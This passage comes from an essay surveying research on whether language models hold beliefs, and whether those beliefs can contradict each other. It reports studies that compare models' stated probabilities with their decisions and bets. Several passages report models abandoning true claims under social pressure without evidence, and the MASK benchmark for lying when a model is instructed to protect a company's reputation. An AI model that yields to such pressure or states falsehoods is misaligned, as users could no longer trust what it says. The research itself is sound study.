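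Probes also make mistakes. If a probe mislabels 1 per cent of statements at random and we apply it to 1,000 pairs of a statement and its negation, it will label both members true in about ten pairs, even if the model is perfectly consistent. Those pairs would be worth investigating only if they kept the same labels when we rephrased the sentences or trained a new probe on different subjects.

To understand the gravity model, researchers could look for one state that encodes the cube law and another that encodes the square law, and edit them one at a time.

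| What the model has | What editing should do |
|---|---|
| two contradictory beliefs | editing one state changes the model's calculations but not its corrections of other people's texts, and editing the other does the reverse |
| one uncertain opinion | editing a single state changes both |
| one belief, and a record of what somebody else thinks | editing the record changes only what the model writes about that person |
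| one belief, and a faulty probe | editing what the probe reads as the other belief changes neither |

The result in the top row would not be enough to show that the states are beliefs if each affected only one kind of task. The state for the square law might just be a habit of objecting to unfamiliar sentences. To count as a belief, it should also guide the model when it draws up a physics syllabus or checks a student's homework, and the state for the cube law should affect as wide a range of tasks.

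The two beliefs must also belong to one believer at one time. If the believer is the model, its weights could store both laws even if no single conversation drew on both. If the believer is the instance, researchers would have to find both in a single conversation. They could ask the model to calculate an orbit, then correct a passage about gravity, and then calculate another orbit. If it used the cube law, rejected it and then used it again, all without new evidence, it would be hard to say that it had simply changed its mind.

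## Testing whether beliefs predict what language models do

An instrumentalist can study the gravity model without looking for two laws inside it. For her, a language model has beliefs if ascribing them helps us predict what it will do, and experiments can test whether ascribing them helps. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder describes two extremes. At one, an agent's response to one situation gives us no information about its response to another, so nobody could usefully describe it as having beliefs. At the other, an agent always chooses the action with the best expected result given its probabilities, so anyone who knows its probabilities and aims can predict what it will do.

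Wilder adds that predictability is not enough, since a clock is predictable too. Any behaviour also fits some strange enough set of beliefs and desires. If a chatbot calls the old bridge safe and then plans Joan's route around it, it may still believe the bridge is safe but want her to enjoy the view on the other route. He concludes that a test must assume something about how a roughly rational agent's beliefs would affect its actions, as Dennett's intentional stance does.

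### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three subjects:

- In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and so on. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf is a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them. The model reads the transcript of a game so far, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
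- In the scientific cases, the model reads about two conditions in a survey experiment. The unknown is whether the average result was higher in the first.

Each model got 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, once as a number, once as a choice of five ranges and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these let the model choose its own standard for acting. Of the other 12, four gave a probability at which to act, four said how much worse a missed case would be than a needless test, and four offered a bet.

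If a model has a degree of belief that a patient is ill, all 16 answers should depend on it. Smolin and Wilder represent it by a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question they assume that

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model says yes. The number z belongs to the case and is the same for every question, while α and β belong to the question and are the same for every case. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They also assume that the probabilities a model states in numbers scatter around z. Without such restrictions the test would be worthless, because a complicated enough formula could squeeze any 16 answers out of one number.

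The test then runs as follows:

1. Using most of the cases, estimate α and β for each question.
2. For a new patient, look only at the model's three statements of how likely the illness is, and infer z from them.
3. Use z to predict the 13 decisions, and compare the predictions with what the model decided.
4. Do the same in reverse, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the three statements.

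The predictions were scored on pairs of patients, one whom the model chose to screen and one whom it did not. A prediction was right if it put the first patient higher, so guessing would get half the pairs right. For the most capable models, the predictions got between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs right and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. They did much worse for the weaker models, and the scores roughly followed the models' general ability. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that all the other answers gave together.

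A simple risk calculator would also pass this test. It could turn a patient's age and medical history into a probability and recommend screening whenever that probability is above the level named in the question. All its answers about the patient would then be based on the same number. McCarthy would ascribe to it a belief about the patient's kidneys, but most realists would not. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

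But their models are more versatile than the calculator. Smolin and Wilder also fitted one equation to decisions in two subjects, posed in two ways, and used it to predict decisions in the third subject, posed in the third way. The predictions remained very accurate for the strongest models. Someone who had only noticed that a model tends to recommend screening for older patients could not have predicted its votes in Werewolf from that pattern.

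### Refusing a good bet

One of the bets gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if she is not. A model that puts the probability of illness at 60 per cent should accept it, because the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. The expected gain is zero at a probability of one-third, so the model should accept at any higher probability. If the model says "60 per cent" but refuses the bet, we might conclude that it has two contrary beliefs, one that it reports and another that puts the probability below one-third and guides its bets.

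The equation allows another explanation, which is that the model has the wrong threshold for accepting the bet. The threshold is the value of z at which a model is equally likely to accept or refuse, and it is reached when log(z / (1 − z)) equals −α/β. For this bet it should be 33.3 per cent. If the model's threshold is 70 per cent instead, it will usually refuse when z is 60 per cent, even though it believes exactly what it said. The table shows how often a model would accept if β is 4, and compares this with a model whose bets depend on a separate belief unrelated to what it says.

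| Probability the model states | Accepts, with a threshold of 33.3% | Accepts, with a threshold of 70% | Accepts, with a separate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0% | 15% |
| 40% | 76% | 1% | 15% |
| 60% | 99% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 15% |

The last two models behave alike at 60 per cent, so we can't tell them apart from a single refusal and have to look at other patients. The model with the high threshold accepts the bet for the patients to whom it gives the highest probability of illness, while the model with a separate belief refuses just as often for those patients as for anyone else.

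The instructions "screen if the probability is at least 33.3 per cent", "a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test" and "you gain 2 or lose 1" should all lead to the same decision, but Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. They point out that risk aversion could make this difference rational. The difference almost disappeared in the strongest models.

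They also tested directly whether one hidden number per case was enough. If a model had one belief guiding its statements and another guiding its decisions, adding a second number should improve the predictions. The second number made no detectable difference in any of the 27 combinations of model and subject.

This is good evidence that these models do not commonly have contrary beliefs about patients, players and experiments. It would not reveal contradictory beliefs about three patients out of 500, since those three would barely affect the average. It also would not reveal a second belief that always rose and fell with the first, because a single number would describe both. An instrumentalist would say that a model like this has one belief and an odd threshold.

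### Copies of one conversation

The 16 questions about a case were separate prompts, so these results show that different instances of a strong model largely agree. To measure how much instances differ, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times. They then copied each piece of reasoning into five new conversations and asked for a probability. With 30 cases per subject, this gave 750 answers for each model and subject.

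About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the instance had produced. For example, if copies with one piece of reasoning answered 20 and 40 per cent, and copies with another answered 40 and 60, the four answers would have a variance of 200. The averages for the two pieces of reasoning, 30 and 50, would have a variance of 100, half of the total.

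Instances that have reasoned differently therefore have somewhat different beliefs about the same patient, but their beliefs still have much in common. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict decisions made after another, though less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decisions.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar difference. When researchers asked for probabilities in separate conversations, the answers frequently broke basic rules of probability. When they asked within a single dialogue, the stronger models' answers mostly followed them. This is only weak evidence for treating the instance as the believer, because an instance that has already told Joan the bridge is 70 per cent likely to be safe can read that answer and subtract it from 100 to get the probability that the bridge is unsafe, even if it would otherwise have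 given a different number.

### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured how confident each model was that an event would happen, then told it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models often did so in fewer than half.

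Pal and colleagues asked models to bet under two different goals, one of which rewards caution. The directions of a model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of 85 to 90 per cent, so the bets were not random. They agreed with one another but not with what the models said, as we would expect if one belief guided the models' words and another guided their bets.

A faulty betting strategy could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident that an event will happen, and the market says 80 per cent. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents but is worth only 60 cents to the model. The opposite ticket costs 20 cents and is worth 40 cents. The model should therefore bet against the event, even though it thinks the event is more likely than not. A model that always backs the outcome it thinks more likely will consistently bet on the wrong side in such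 cases. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on artificial examples such as a fair coin, but in those examples the prompt supplies the probability, so the model does not have to weigh its own opinion against the market's.

The prompt also described the market as fair. If a model took this to mean that the market's probability was accurate, it should have moved its own estimate from 60 per cent towards 80 before betting. Its bet would then reflect new evidence, and comparing that bet with its earlier answer would wrongly suggest a conflict.

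Pal and colleagues also tested whether models stand by their answers. A model told "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" should abandon its answer more readily when it is less confident. They scored this from −1 to +1, where +1 means that a model always abandons its answers more readily the less confident it is, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to its answers, but +0.64 when they asked it repeatedly and counted how often it gave the same answer. The model's behaviour under challenge was the same in both calculations, so some apparent conflicts between belief and action may come from how researchers measure belief.

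### Faulty updating and incoherent probabilities

A rational believer updates her credences by Bayes' theorem when she gets new evidence. Suppose a doctor's credence that a patient has diabetes is 0.3, and she then sees a test result that 80 per cent of diabetics and 40 per cent of other people get. Her new credence should be (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.46.

Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were for people with and without the disease, and used the replies to calculate what the second answer should have been. The average squared difference between the second answer and the calculated one ranged from 0.06 to about 0.25, or a gap of roughly 24 to 50 percentage points.

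Few doctors could say how common a particular combination of age, weight and blood sugar is among diabetics, so part of the gap may come from the models' poor estimates of this rather than from how they revised their answers. But that does not explain the team's finding that, for every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, although the model had more information by then.

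Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probability estimates are themselves wrong, so a model that reasons perfectly from them reaches wrong conclusions more reliably.

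Models also seem to get worse at updating their beliefs as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing strategic games updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but that in some games the match with Bayes' theorem had fallen by more than half by the tenth round.

Updating badly doesn't amount to holding contradictory beliefs, since someone who does it still has only one credence in a claim at any moment. Incoherent probabilities at a single time are closer to a contradiction. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that early models often gave incoherent probabilities, with errors that resembled people's.

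In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of incoherence from a mismatch between words and actions. They gave four medical tasks to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. One of their tests checks whether a model's stated probability includes all the information it has about whether the patient is ill. For example, a model might give two patients the same 20 per cent probability of disease but diagnose only the first. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than others with the same stated probability, its decisions must be using information that its stated probabilities leave out.

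All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. But for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by only about 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. To pass a second test, a model's decisions had to shift in a consistent direction as its stated probabilities rose. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models behave almost as if they believed the probabilities they state.

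The same models did worse at keeping their probabilities consistent with one another. If half of all patients are over 60, and the chance of illness is 30 per cent for them and 10 per cent for the others, then a patient of unknown age must have a 20 per cent chance of illness. The models' answers often broke this rule, and the models that did well on the decision tests were not necessarily more consistent. A model can therefore have degrees of belief that guide its decisions but break the rules of probability, as people's do.

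### Answers that drift or give way

A rational person's credence should not change just because someone asks her the same question again. If she is 60 per cent confident now, the average of the credences she might have after her next answer should also be 60 per cent, since her own answer gives her no new evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, in *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They told each model to answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each option at every step.

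In Kim and colleagues' example with Llama, the probabilities drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. They suggest that the model has a coherent belief all along and needs a few answers to reach it, but their accuracy figures are evidence against this. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 50 per cent when they inferred its belief from a long series of answers. When they started the series with five of the model's ordinary answers, accuracy returned to 78 per cent. The model may be copying the pattern of letters in the preceding answers, in which case the drift is weak evidence of what it believes about the question.

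Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of claims that people rarely give up. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. A conversation began with a false statement, such as that the Earth is flat or that 2 + 2 = 5, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied different kinds of pressure, in various orders, without offering evidence about the claim itself. They might get the model to agree that it and the user were partners who needed to share their beliefs, or that it knew nothing first-hand.

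Across the models and claims they tested, the researchers found conversations in which a model gave in to pressure. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends trust each other. Some of the newer models resisted pressure that had worked on the older ones, but for each of the five claims, at least one conversation got a model to give in. Because the researchers were looking for any route that worked, their results show that a model can give in, but not how often it would in ordinary use. They also counted a model as giving in if it only suspended judgment. In one conversation about the Moon landings, GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept that they were faked, without saying that they were.

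Someone who says that Madrid is the capital of Spain and later says that Barcelona is doesn't necessarily hold contradictory beliefs. She might have changed her mind, or she might be humouring a persistent friend. If a language model switched its answer in the same way, researchers could test whether it still used the first one by asking it to address a letter to the Spanish prime minister's office, without mentioning capitals. If it wrote "Madrid", it would still be using the belief it had disowned. It might then have contradictory beliefs if it also used the claim about Barcelona in other tasks, but it might equally have said "Barcelona" to please the user.

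The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, tries to distinguish lies from mistakes. It elicits a model's answers about some fact in neutral conditions, then puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to say something false, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral ones, the benchmark counts it as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent with each other, the benchmark does not credit the model with a belief on the matter, so nothing the model says about it can count as a lie.

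Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK assumes models have beliefs that questions can reveal, and their own results support this assumption for strong models. But the benchmark's consistency check cannot detect contradictory beliefs, because a model that had them would give conflicting answers to neutral prompts, and the benchmark would group it with models that have no opinion.

### Recognising a conflict in somebody else's words

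The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents herself as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of whether 12 language models recognise the absurdity. The researchers showed the models 200 sentences of this form, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether the speaker, Robin, made sense.

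Like people, the models generally accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the models accepted the sentence much more often, by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned first. This change of setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points.

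This may not show that the models understand how assertion and belief are related, because their written reasoning suggested that they were often applying a rule they had learned about the paradox. Some mentioned Moore in nearly every case. Zheng and colleagues also asked what a speaker in a given state of mind could say and, separately, what state of mind a speaker of a given sentence could be in. The two sets of answers often didn't match.

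The experiment does not test whether models have contradictory beliefs, since a person can spot an inconsistency in a friend's remarks and miss one in her own. Also, Robin says only that she lacks a belief. Someone aware of her own contradictory beliefs could instead say "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't", a form that Zheng and colleagues set aside.

### Which conflicts survive a comparison

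The studies that found the most disorder mostly used weaker models, or asked for something other than a considered opinion.

| Study | Models | Conflict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and small open models | bets against stated confidence | a poor strategy, or deference to the market |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | decisions use more information than stated probabilities contain | an imperfect report of one belief |
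| Kim and colleagues | two small open models | probabilities drift as answers accumulate | the model imitates its own earlier answers |
| Sokol and colleagues | models available in 2025 and early 2026 | a model abandons a firm claim under pressure | a change of mind, or compliance |
| *From Prompts to Posteriors* | several families of models | probabilities do not fit together across conversations | separate instances, each somewhat uncertain |

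Differences in the models' ability explain part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder found, much as Pal and colleagues did, that small models gave noisy answers that depended heavily on wording, but they saw both problems shrink as models improved. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which larger models broke the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

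The instructions also affect the results. In the diabetes experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter, whereas Smolin and Wilder told theirs to reason first. A doctor who had to answer yes or no immediately would also look less consistent than one who had time to think. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models without reasoning failed to update accurately on evidence even in a simple setting.

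*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes repeatedly asking models factual questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain opposite answers. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow task to study some fault often did. The gravity model also learned its false law through fine-tuning, so even if it has contradictory beliefs, ordinary models may not.

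Two weaknesses do not seem to go away with ability alone. The stronger models in Yamin and colleagues' tests still gave probabilities that did not fit together, which is a case of incoherent credences. Newer models still gave in during some of Sokol and colleagues' conversations, which could involve contradictory beliefs, but nobody can tell from the models' words alone.

### Contradictory beliefs, one noisy belief or none

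To find out which of these a model has, we need to test it on more than one case and in more than one way. Suppose Joan's chatbot says the old bridge is safe when she asks, but plans her route around it. We could give it inspection reports on 100 bridges, ask how safe each one is, and have it plan journeys, price insurance and advise lorry drivers.

| Test | One noisy belief per bridge | Contradictory beliefs | No belief |
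|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question in different words | answers vary around a steady average | answers are steady within one kind of task and opposite in another | the average itself depends on the wording |
| Predict its plans from its statements | one hidden number per bridge is enough | a second number clearly improves the predictions | neither one number nor two help much |
| Show it a new inspection report | statements and plans change together | one can change while the other stays as it was | changes in one answer tell us nothing about the others |

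If the chatbot avoids every bridge it rates below 95 per cent but crosses those it rates above, it has a high threshold for caution, which is compatible with one belief. We should suspect a second belief only if its routes avoid bridges it confidently calls safe and cross others it calls dangerous, and if the pattern of those routes also lets us predict what it will charge for insurance.

Testing what a person believes at a single moment is hard, because each question gives her a chance to change her mind. With a language model, we can copy a conversation up to a certain point and ask each question in a separate copy, as Smolin and Wilder did with pieces of reasoning. The answer in one copy cannot influence the answers in the others. If the model consistently treats a bridge as dangerous in the copies where it plans routes, but consistently calls it safe in the copies where it answers questions,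 a change of mind cannot explain the difference, since all the copies start from the same text.

We should also remove any pressure to please the user, because a model that says a bridge is safe only after the user insists that it is may not believe it.

Researchers could apply the same tests to the gravity model. They could start a conversation with measurements of several planets' orbits that fit the square law, then copy the conversation and ask the model to calculate a new orbit in some copies and correct an essay in others. If the model has a single uncertain opinion, the measurements should make it more likely to use the square law in its calculations and more confident when it rejects the cube law in the essay. If it kept calculating with the cube law while rejecting that law in the essay more firmly than before, a single uncertain opinion would no longer explain its behavior.
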